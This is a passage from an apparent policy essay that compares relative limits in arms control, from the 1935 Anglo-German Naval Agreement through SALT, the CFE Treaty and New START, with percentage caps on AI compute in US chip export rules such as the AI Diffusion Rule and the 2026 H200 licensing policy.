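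The two governments exchanged notes on 18 June 1935. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) describes 35 to 100 as a permanent ratio between the total tonnage of the German fleet and that of the whole British Commonwealth, so this time the dominions' ships counted. In principle, the 35 percent also applied separately to each type of ship. Germany had the right to as much submarine tonnage as the Commonwealth but promised to stay within 45 percent unless it gave notice and discussed the matter first. Extra submarines would still count toward the 35 percent total.

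Treaty limits applied to British tonnage when the governments signed, so the German cap was at first a fixed number, which the First Lord of the Admiralty calculated as 403,008 tons (Hansard, 1935). After those limits expired at the end of 1936, the cap was 35 percent of the Commonwealth's actual tonnage.

The table compares the initial allowances with Germany's modern ships as listed in Papers Past's *German Fleet*, a June 1935 press report, plus twelve small submarines that Germany had announced. It leaves out other warships that Germany was building, including more capital ships. An MP in the same Hansard exchange counted five of the *Deutschland* type, while the press report lists only three. The carrier figure is 35 percent of Britain's treaty allowance. The German tonnages are based on official ship sizes, which Germany understated.

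| Type | German allowance (tons) | German ships counted (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 166,163 | 30,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 47,250 | 0 |
| Cruisers | 118,650 | about 36,000 |
| Destroyers | 52,500 | about 9,600 |
| Submarines, at 45 percent | 23,715 | about 3,000 |

These ships came to about a fifth of the total allowance, so Germany could roughly quintuple this fleet before the cap stopped it.

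The agreement also affected France, which hadn't signed it. Germany's allowance for capital ships was only about 9,000 tons below the 175,000 tons that France had accepted at Washington, so a ratio that left Britain well ahead of Germany put Germany almost level with France. Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, said the news had stupefied him. *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement* (Best, 1981) describes the damage to relations between Britain and France when they needed to act together against Hitler.

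### A cap that became a building programme

Two days after the exchange of notes, a writer giving the official view in a German newspaper listed what Germany was now "entitled" to build. According to the report on Papers Past, the list included two aircraft carriers of 20,000 tons, five heavy cruisers, 32,000 tons of lighter cruisers, up to 43,000 tons of destroyers and 183,750 tons of battleships. The battleship figure was 35 percent of Britain's original Washington allowance of 525,000 tons. The British calculation used the lower total in force after the London treaty, so the two sides' battleship figures already differed by more than 17,000 tons.

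Some British observers read the cap the same way. A few days before the deal, the *Daily Telegraph*'s naval correspondent, Hector Bywater, worked out which ships Germany would have under a 35 percent limit. His list, in another report on Papers Past, includes five battlecruisers that few British ships could have fought successfully.

A limit far above a country's current strength can act as a target because it replaces an argument about whether to build with a schedule for building. German admirals could plan up to a figure that the strongest naval power had accepted, without the diplomatic damage of breaking Versailles for each ship. The separate limits for each type of ship also gave them an outline of the fleet to build. Because ships took years to build, Germany needed to know how large the British fleet would be when its own ships were finished. The British Government's *Memorandum from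 His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) states that Britain supplied forecasts of its strength at the end of 1942 and 1943, "merely to allow Germany to make full use" of its quota.

It's less clear that the agreement increased German building. Hitler had wanted a fleet a third the size of Britain's since 1933, and the 35 percent figure came from Germany. Shortages of steel, shipyards and skilled workers held construction back, and the army and air force had priority. Experts in both countries thought Germany couldn't reach the limit before 1942. When war began in September 1939, Germany had completed five capital ships. Even at their true sizes, they totaled only about 100,000 tons, well below the original allowance of 166,163.

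The limits for particular types of ship mattered sooner. According to the British memorandum, the quota prevented Germany from building more than five cruisers with 8-inch guns. In December 1938 Germany announced that it would use its right to match the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage.

Some historians, including Joseph Maiolo, think the limits on each type of ship served Britain well. In their view, the limits encouraged Germany to build a smaller copy of the British fleet, which British admirals expected to defeat easily, instead of submarines and fast cruisers for attacking merchant ships. In 1938 a senior German naval planner criticised his own navy's building priorities for much the same reason. If Maiolo is right, the agreement helped Britain more by influencing which kinds of ships Germany built than by limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one.

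Germany ended the agreement before its total fleet reached the limit. In January 1939 Hitler gave priority to Plan Z, a fleet with ten battleships that would have far exceeded the ratio. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence at the end of March. In a memorandum of 27 April, the German Government (1939) claimed that British "encirclement" had removed the basis for the agreement. Britain replied that the agreement was permanent and had no provision for one side to withdraw alone. It also cancelled its forecasts, which was about all it could do under the agreement.

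### When the leader's growth raises the follower's limit

The German allowance of 403,008 tons corresponded to a Commonwealth fleet of about 1.15 million tons. If Britain had expanded that fleet to 1.5 million tons, Germany could have had 525,000, an increase of more than 120,000 tons without any new concession. Three more British battleships of 35,000 tons each would have allowed Germany to build one of the same size.

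Measured by Churchill's method of subtraction, Britain's lead would still have grown, from about 750,000 tons to 975,000. So whether a leader should worry about raising its rival's limit depends on what it fears. A larger surplus helps in a battle between fleets, but it helps little if a certain number of enemy ships can threaten merchant shipping however many warships Britain has.

Britain also had to plan for Japan, and any ship it built for the Pacific increased the tonnage that Germany could keep in the North Sea. Under a percentage cap on compute, such as the proposed 10 percent limit for China, every ten extra chips that American companies bought to serve ordinary customers would likewise allow China one more. The leader could prevent this only by slowing its own growth or by adding a fixed ceiling for the follower, which the 1935 agreement lacked once the older treaties expired.

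The cap also begins to restrain the follower much later if the leader is growing. A country that starts at a fifth of its allowance, roughly Germany's position based on the ships in the table, can grow its stock fivefold before reaching the limit if the leader's stock stays constant, and tenfold if the leader's stock doubles.

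## Equal ceilings and share limits in Cold War arms control

Cold War negotiators argued mostly about relative strength but wrote their limits as fixed numbers, as the naval powers had done at the Washington Naval Conference. Their job was harder because the two sides' weapons were less alike than the naval powers' battleships had been, so whether two nuclear forces were equal depended on what the negotiators counted.

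### Unequal numbers in SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear weapons in May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Their five-year Interim Agreement covered launchers, meaning silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and launch tubes on submarines. The table gives the numbers from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

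| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A country could add submarine tubes only by dismantling older launchers. The United States, for example, could gain its 54 extra tubes by giving up 54 old ICBMs (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The totals therefore stayed close to their starting levels of 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of 38 percent.

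The United States accepted the smaller number because it was ahead in things the agreement didn't count. According to *SALT II*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Defense, American forces had more warheads, more accurate missiles, and a lead in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let a single missile send warheads to several targets. The agreement also left out bombers and American nuclear forces based in Europe.

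Supporters also argued that the agreed balance was better than the one the United States would have faced after five years without a deal, according to an analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2022). This was a reasonable defence because the Soviet Union was building quickly, but it relied on a forecast that nobody could test once the freeze began.

The American advantages were less durable than the Soviet one. The agreement fixed the number of launchers but let both sides improve their missiles, and the Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973, 15 months after signing.

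Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence budgets, objected to the unequal numbers. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that wouldn't set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. The Nixon administration supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. It needed Jackson's goodwill because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nixon also let him choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the next talks.

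If both countries insist on at least equality, their target ratios r and s multiply to exactly 1, so their goals are compatible only if they agree on what to count.

### Equality at 2,400

While preparing for SALT II in 1972, American officials considered three equal ceilings on the combined number of missile launchers and bombers: 2,200 (the American level at the time), 2,500 (the Soviet level) and about 1,500. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate but doubted that Congress would pay to reach it. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, cared more about equality than about the level, and preferred equal ceilings, even at 2,500, to an agreement that let the Soviet Union have more launchers.

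In October 1974 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. He justified the difference as compensation for British and French missile submarines. Kissinger saw no military objection, since the American programme came to only 1,976 launchers and bombers, but he warned President Gerald Ford about the political reaction to unequal numbers. At Vladivostok a month later, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 each, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The American limit was now 200 higher than in Brezhnev's offer, while the Soviet limit was unchanged.

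Ford defended the deal by pointing out that the ceiling of 2,400 was lower than American intelligence estimates of what the Soviet Union might otherwise build. But *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, an article in *Daedalus*, argued that the deal placed no substantial controls on any existing or planned weapons. The disagreement was again about what the Soviet Union would have done without a deal.

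The two countries signed the SALT II treaty in 1979. It started from the Vladivostok totals and would have lowered the ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250, but the United States never ratified it.

The talks also gave officials a reason to want more weapons programmes. Elliot Richardson, who became defense secretary in 1973, hoped to trade new American weapons for Soviet concessions. He asked the Joint Chiefs whether the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber gave him enough leverage, and added, "Can we propose another program?" His successor, James Schlesinger, wanted to threaten a general build-up. Kissinger's staff thought only real programmes gave leverage, and dismissed the others as "no more than a gleam in the Pentagon eye". Both Trident and the B-1 were already in development, so it's hard to say how much the talks increased American weapons production.

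### Launchers, warheads and throw weight

A limit on launchers lets each side put more warheads on each missile. With three warheads each, as on the American Minuteman III, 1,320 missiles carry 3,960 warheads. With ten each, as on the Soviet SS-18, they carry 13,200.

The Defense Department's history concludes that SALT made the arms race worse because it left MIRVs and modernisation unrestricted. That may give the treaties too much blame, since the United States had begun deploying MIRVs before it signed the first one. But the launcher limits did make adding warheads to each missile the obvious legal way to expand an arsenal. This also made a surprise attack more tempting, because an attacker could destroy many warheads by hitting one silo.

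Kissinger told his colleagues that the real question was "how do we define equality". He listed possible meanings, including equal numbers of launchers and warheads, equal ability to strike first and equal ability to retaliate. Schlesinger wanted to count throw weight, which American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* defines as the maximum weight a missile can lift into a trajectory. A missile with more throw weight can carry more warheads or bigger ones. The SS-18 had about eight times the throw weight of the Minuteman III.

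Whether two forces counted as equal depended on the unit of measurement. In 1973 Schlesinger's team drafted a proposal under which each side would have 1,000 ICBMs carrying 3,000 warheads, but the Soviet missiles would have had 3 million pounds of throw weight and the American ones 1.7 million.

American officials then considered equal limits on the throw weight of missiles with MIRVs. Two of their options set the limit for ICBMs at 1.3 million pounds, the total for the 550 Minuteman IIIs the United States planned to have. The same allowance would have covered only about 69 SS-18s, whereas earlier American proposals would have let the Soviet Union keep 313 heavy missiles. The Soviet government rejected equal throw weight in the summer of 1974. Its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also objected that the cruise missiles American bombers could carry amounted to "11,000 free warheads" outside the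 2,400 total.

The best unit can also change as technology improves. General Edward Rowny, the officer Jackson had chosen, eventually opposed SALT II. He recalled that Americans had at first thought the number of Soviet warheads unimportant because American missiles were more accurate, but that the number became very important once the Soviet Union caught up in accuracy.

The treaties continued to limit launchers partly because satellites could count them. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, although governments were really worried about the nuclear warheads on them. Satellites couldn't see MIRVs, so the United States proposed that once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them, whatever it actually carried. American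 officials worried that such rules might also apply to their own single-warhead Minuteman II and use up part of their allowance.

### The same problem with compute

A limit on the number of AI chips would work much like a limit on launchers. Chips are the easiest thing to count, but a country allowed only a million of them would have a strong reason to replace each one with a faster model. A country with many slow chips would probably want the limit to apply to total performance instead, while one with fewer but faster chips would readily accept a limit on their number.

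Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, accounts for a chip's speed but not its memory. Memory matters especially when a chip runs a finished model, so two countries with equal TPP could serve very different numbers of users or AI agents. Different measures of compute can diverge widely in a single year, as Li's two measures of growth showed.

Training operations are closer to what many safety proposals aim to limit, but a rival can't count them by satellite. Lamberth and Scharre still think training is the best stage to control, because a finished model can spread quickly and needs much less compute to use than to train.

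Counting by type could help with chips that a manufacturer has deliberately slowed down. A treaty could count every chip at the highest performance that any version of its design has reached, so that nobody could gain by secretly removing the restriction. The drawback would be the same as with the Minuteman II, since chips that really were slower would use up more of the allowance than their performance justified.

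### A third of a fixed total

In November 1990 the sixteen members of NATO and six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains and gave each group the same ceilings, including 20,000 tanks. A "sufficiency rule" also limited any one country to about a third of the two groups' combined total. The table uses figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*.

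| Weapon | Both groups together | Maximum for one country | Share of total | Soviet limit within its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% | 1,500 |

In practice the rule was about the Soviet Union, which had two-thirds of its group's tank allowance. Germany had the next-largest allowance of any country, at 4,166 tanks.

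The sufficiency rule is a share limit, but the treaty expressed it as fixed numbers based on a fixed total. If the limit had instead been one-third of the tanks that countries actually owned, the Soviet Union could have had at most R/2 tanks, where R is the number owned by all the other countries together. The other countries' allowances came to 25,992 tanks, which would give a Soviet limit of 12,996, close to the real one. But if NATO had then bought 1,000 more tanks, the Soviet Union could have had 500 more, and if NATO had scrapped 1,000, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 500. Fixing the total removed both effects. The treaty also stated that one country's reductions did not entitle any other country to a higher limit.

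Countries could still trade allowances within their group. If the group had allocated its full ceiling, a country that wanted a higher limit had to persuade an ally to accept a lower one and give all the parties 90 days' notice. Each country was responsible only for its own limit, so if a group went over its ceiling, the others could tell who had broken the treaty.

Countries had 40 months after the treaty took effect to make their reductions, with a quarter due in the first 16. By 1995 they had destroyed about 50,000 weapons, according to RFE/RL, almost a third as many as the 157,600 that the treaty let the two groups keep. Governments later cut their forces much further than the treaty required, presumably because the Cold War was over. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports that NATO's 22 parties to the treaty held 61,281 weapons by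 January 2007, although the original sixteen alone were allowed 78,800.

The Warsaw Pact, one of the treaty's two groups, dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect, and eight of the Soviet Union's successor states divided its allowance in 1992. Former Pact members then applied to join NATO. Once admitted, they would have belonged to NATO while still counting towards the Pact group's ceiling.

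Russia wanted a version of the sufficiency rule that would limit a whole alliance. IFSH, a German peace research institute, saw this as an attempt to restrict NATO's ability to take in new members. The allies would have had to redistribute their national ceilings after each round of enlargement, and none would have accepted cuts beyond a certain point. In 1999 the parties agreed to replace the group ceilings with limits for individual countries, but the revised treaty never took effect. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and, according to *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox, 2020), abandoned it in 2015.

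A compute treaty with one ceiling for the United States and its allies and another for China and its partners could have similar problems. Its parties would need rules for countries that change sides and for countries that host data centres for both sides.

### From two parties to three

Lamberth and Scharre reviewed more than a century of arms control to find out why some agreements hold. Countries are most willing to limit weapons that do great harm but have little military value. Agreements work better when the rules are clear, the parties can control their own forces and check on each other, and few countries have to take part. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Countries mostly comply because they fear their rivals will respond in kind.

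Nuclear weapons have enormous military value, and the treaties that limited them were complicated. Lamberth and Scharre think it helped that only the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree, and that the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime rather than using them in war. AI compute is similarly valuable, so an agreement to limit it would probably also depend on having few parties.

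New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last of these agreements. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, so the parties no longer had to rely on launcher counts alone.

New START expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what might replace the treaty. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits, but President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wanted a new agreement that included China.

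In late September a Kremlin spokesman said US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). By December negotiations still hadn't started.

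China's main objection is that its arsenal is much smaller, a point that Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) also raises. Chinese officials say the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. In 2025, China was estimated to have about 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each, including retired ones.

It's hard to find a limit that suits the United States, Russia and China. Equal ceilings of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while equal ceilings near China's present level would require the other two to give up most of theirs. A ratio would openly give China a lower rank, as the Washington treaty did with Japan.

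A third country can also make two others' goals incompatible. Suppose the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, while Russia wants to match the United States. Britain once had a similar goal of matching France and Russia. The United States and Russia can both meet their goals only if China has no warheads. Brezhnev raised an early version of this problem when he asked for 200 extra launchers to offset the British and French submarines. He could drop the request because 200 was small compared with the ceiling of 2,400, but China's arsenal is larger and still growing.

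The Arms Control Association suggests that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the Americans and Russians negotiate a successor to New START. Like SALT I, a freeze would temporarily fix unequal numbers. But in 1972 the United States had more warheads and better missiles to make up for having fewer launchers, and China has no obvious advantage of that kind to offset its smaller force.

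## Chip export limits tied to American supply

The Cold War treaties set numerical limits that both sides had negotiated. In 2025 and 2026 the United States, acting on its own, issued two chip export rules that used percentages to tie the computing power companies could send abroad to what they kept or sold at home. The Trump administration withdrew the first, the AI Diffusion Rule, before companies had to comply with it. The second has covered Nvidia's H200 and similar chips since January 2026, but few of those chips have reached mainland China.

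### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has required licences to export certain advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the requirement to the whole world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It said that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from AI that trusted organisations ran securely, so the rule sorted countries and companies by how far the United States trusted them.

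The law firm King & Spalding lists an exception for 18 allies and partners, which could import chips largely without individual licences. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under tight restrictions. Most of the world fell into a middle group. GZERO Media (2025) pointed out that this group included strategic partners such as Mexico, Switzerland and Israel.

Large cloud companies could apply for a general approval to build data centres in the middle group if they met three percentage limits on where they placed their AI compute. Two of these limits appear in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Other buyers in the middle group had fixed quotas, measured in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the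 numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Limit | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US cloud company, minimum in the United States | 50% of its AI compute | Relative |
| Approved cloud company, maximum outside the United States and the 18 allies | 25% of its AI compute | Relative |
| Approved cloud company, maximum in any one middle-group country | 7% of its AI compute | Relative |
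| Each middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s | Fixed |
| Each company with a separate approval for one country, by the end of 2027 | About 320,000 H100s | Fixed |

Suppose an American cloud company had a million H100-equivalents. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, so using the full 250,000 would take at least four countries. Chips under these approvals didn't count towards the national quotas, so one American company could have put more chips in a country than that country's whole quota of 50,000.

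The percentages did not cap total compute. A company at all its limits could place 7,000 more chips in a given country by adding 100,000 worldwide, at least 50,000 of them in the United States. The rule therefore gave companies that wanted to expand abroad a reason to build at home, which was presumably part of its purpose.

The fixed quotas would have become tighter in relative terms as the industry grew. If raw compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li measured, a company's 7 percent would rise from 70,000 chips to about 470,000 in two years, while the national quota stayed at 50,000. Countries in the middle group would have depended increasingly on American cloud companies or on special approvals from the American government.

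Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that companies would also have needed a licence under the rule to export the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This compute threshold was adjustable, according to AGORA's policy database entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

### Objections and withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world". Nvidia called the policy "misguided" and predicted that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The think tank ITIF (2025) criticised American chip controls more broadly, arguing that sudden policy changes hurt American firms while Chinese chipmakers received full state support, including a $47.5 billion investment fund set up in 2024.

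A country that resented its quota could in theory have bought Chinese chips instead, but this danger was probably small at first because China didn't have enough chips for itself. Chinese AI companies call the shortage their critical bottleneck, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The diplomatic objection was harder to answer. Like the Washington naval ratio, the rule publicly ranked countries, and it put some friendly governments in the second rank without consulting them.

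On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It promised a replacement, but none had appeared by March 2026, when the government withdrew another planned rule, as Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* reports. No company had to rearrange its data centres to meet the percentages, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

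### Half of American shipments

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials previously reviewed applications to export such chips with a presumption of denial. They now review them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter makes several certifications.

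For each product, the exporter must certify, among other things, that the total processing power sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total covers shipments from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Because both totals cover the same product, the limit also works as a limit on the number of chips. If American customers had received 1.7 million H200s, up to 850,000 could go to China and Macau. If American customers then received another 100,000, the next application could add 50,000. A chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero because none would have shipped to American customers.

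The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American customers. The chips can't go to military or intelligence users. The buyer has to screen its own customers, describe its physical security and list anyone in China, Russia or six other places who will use the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to pass through the country on their way to China. According to CNAS, this lets the US government collect 25 percent of their value as an import tariff, which may avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

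Applications that don't meet the 50 percent condition go back to a presumption of denial, but officials can still approve them. CNAS therefore calls the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint". The ratio is weaker than a cap because the government that set it can make exceptions without amending it.

### The administration's case

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, argued that controls should change with technology and that supervised H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also lists claimed benefits to American manufacturing and taxpayers. According to the rule, the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's and to protect the supply of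 chips to American customers.

The growth of American compute gives this case some support. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead would still widen if US compute kept growing about threefold a year and exports to China stayed at a fixed amount. It thinks this would reduce the harm to national security but not eliminate it.

Members of Congress and expert witnesses were overwhelmingly sceptical at a hearing the day after the rule came out, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would require 30 days' notice to Congress before the government issued a licence. Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would tie exports to American supply by requiring exporters to offer chips to American businesses before selling them to China.

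Several of the certifications are hard to verify. CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly promise not to divert factory capacity, because the H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said advanced capacity was about a third of what customers wanted. CNAS also thinks it is unrealistic to expect Chinese cloud companies to report their customers against the Communist Party's wishes. In an earlier case, Huawei probably used another company as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* also describes the guidelines as tough but their enforcement as weak.

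The 50 percent condition is one of the easier ones to check, since Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and officials can inspect its records. The main uncertainty is where customers use the chips. A chip that an American cloud company installs in Malaysia shouldn't count towards the American total, and neither should one that a customer resells abroad.

### From two million chips to 850,000

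Nvidia hasn't published the figures needed to calculate the allowance, so CNAS estimated it. Epoch AI's data suggested that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. The H200 came out in 2024, and CNAS attributed two million of the total to it. CNAS then assumed that 85 percent of those H200s, or 1.7 million, went to the United States. Half of that gives an estimated allowance of 850,000 chips.

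The 85 percent figure comes from estimates of where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025. The United States had 74.4 percent of their computing power, and other countries, excluding China, had 11.5 percent. These shares are only an indirect measure of H200 sales. The allowance would be 750,000 at 75 percent and 950,000 at 95 percent.

CNAS also adds AMD's MI325X, the only other chip that meets the rule's criteria and falls under the 25 percent tariff. AMD had sold the equivalent of about 97,000 H200s, which raises China's allowance to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

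Estimates of two million or more count every type of chip eligible under the rule, including the H100, which is as fast as the H200 but has less memory. Applying the same 85 percent to all 4.3 million Hopper chips gives an allowance of about 1.8 million, and other AMD chips bring CNAS's total to 2.3 million H200-equivalents. CNAS prefers the lower figure because it expects the government to approve only the chips on which it collects the tariff. This is a guess about policy, since the rule allows the larger number.

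Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimates in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that selling China one million H200s would increase the AI compute it installed that year by 250 percent. This implies that China would otherwise install about 400,000 H200-equivalents, close to CNAS's estimate of 390,000 for Chinese production in 2026.

That baseline is uncertain. CNAS averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, one from SemiAnalysis and one from Bloomberg, and the higher is more than twice the lower. A million H200s would add about 440 percent under the lower forecast and 180 percent under the higher one. All these percentages compare one year's additions. The percentage increase in China's total stock would be smaller because China already had chips from earlier years.

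### A ratio of sales and a ratio of stocks

A limit of 50 percent is based on sales of one product and leaves out the rest of each country's stock, including chips that China makes itself, smuggles in or rents abroad. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the United States will keep at least twice as much computing power as China.

In the earlier example of two countries with 10 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, the larger country leads by ten to one. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the full allowance of 850,000 H200s would raise the smaller country's stock to 1.85 million and cut the lead to 5.4 to one without breaking the rule. The proposed 10 to 1 rule, by contrast, would stop new sales as soon as the lead fell below ten to one.

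The H200 rule can't change the balance much further, because American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips. CNAS found that cumulative American purchases of the H200, to which the limit is tied, had levelled off during 2025, so the limit was nearly fixed. CNAS's argument that the American lead would keep growing depends on the limit being nearly fixed.

The formula would allow China more computing power if it were applied to newer chips. McGuire warns about doing this, and CNAS says that applying it to Blackwell would mean a "quantum leap" in China's AI capacity. If a chip were twice as fast as the H200 and sold as many units, the allowance would be worth 1.7 million H200s. The allowance would also keep rising, because American companies would still be buying the chip.

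If the formula covered every chip in the American stock of 10 million, the smaller country could immediately buy 5 million and have 6 million in total. The United States accepted the same ten-to-six ratio with Japan in 1922.

The lead would shrink even if the formula applied only to new chips, and it would shrink sooner if American companies bought faster. For example, the lead would shrink if the larger stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the smaller country always bought half as many chips as the larger one added, and neither country retired any.

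| | Larger stock | Smaller stock | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 | 9 million |
| After one year | 26 million | 9 million | 2.9 to 1 | 17 million |
| After two years | 67.6 million | 29.8 million | 2.3 to 1 | 37.8 million |

With growth of 58 percent a year, the ratio would still be about four to one after one year. In both cases the ratio falls towards two to one, because new chips eventually outnumber those each country started with. The absolute difference keeps growing, so the leader still gains by Churchill's method of subtraction.

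The limit would weaken further as American chips are retired, because the rule counts all American shipments since a product's launch, including chips no longer in use. If American companies had scrapped half of their 1.7 million H200s, China could still buy 850,000, and the two countries would have the same number in service.

### Who gains from American purchases

Nvidia can sell one more H200 to China for every two it sells for use in the United States. If it had nearly used up this allowance, it could profit from discounting H200s at home. Giving up $2,000 on each of two American sales would be worthwhile if it allowed a Chinese sale that made more than $4,000 in profit. The government also benefits from higher sales, because it collects a quarter of the chips' value.

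American AI companies don't gain from a larger H200 allowance for China, and they can avoid raising it by buying Blackwell chips instead. Britain had no such option after 1936, because almost any warship it built raised the limit on the German fleet. If Washington extended the formula to newer chips, American AI companies would be in Britain's position, since the chips they bought to stay ahead would let China buy more of the same kind.

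Nvidia hasn't yet had a reason to push American sales for this purpose, because the allowance hasn't been the constraint. A ratio that applies to each product separately also lets buyers substitute other products, much as the Washington treaty left room for cruisers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at list prices totalling over $35 billion (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). These orders don't use up any of the H200 allowance.

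### Few chips have reached mainland China

China began restricting H200 purchases as soon as the United States allowed them. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips couldn't enter the country, and other officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. CNAS thought the vague guidance helped Beijing by keeping up demand for Huawei's chips, giving China leverage before a summit planned for April and leaving officials free to change course.

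The American government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten such allowances would total a million chips, slightly more than CNAS's estimate of the whole H200 limit, though some companies may have received smaller allowances.

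In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). That month Chinese officials were reportedly offering companies permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August.

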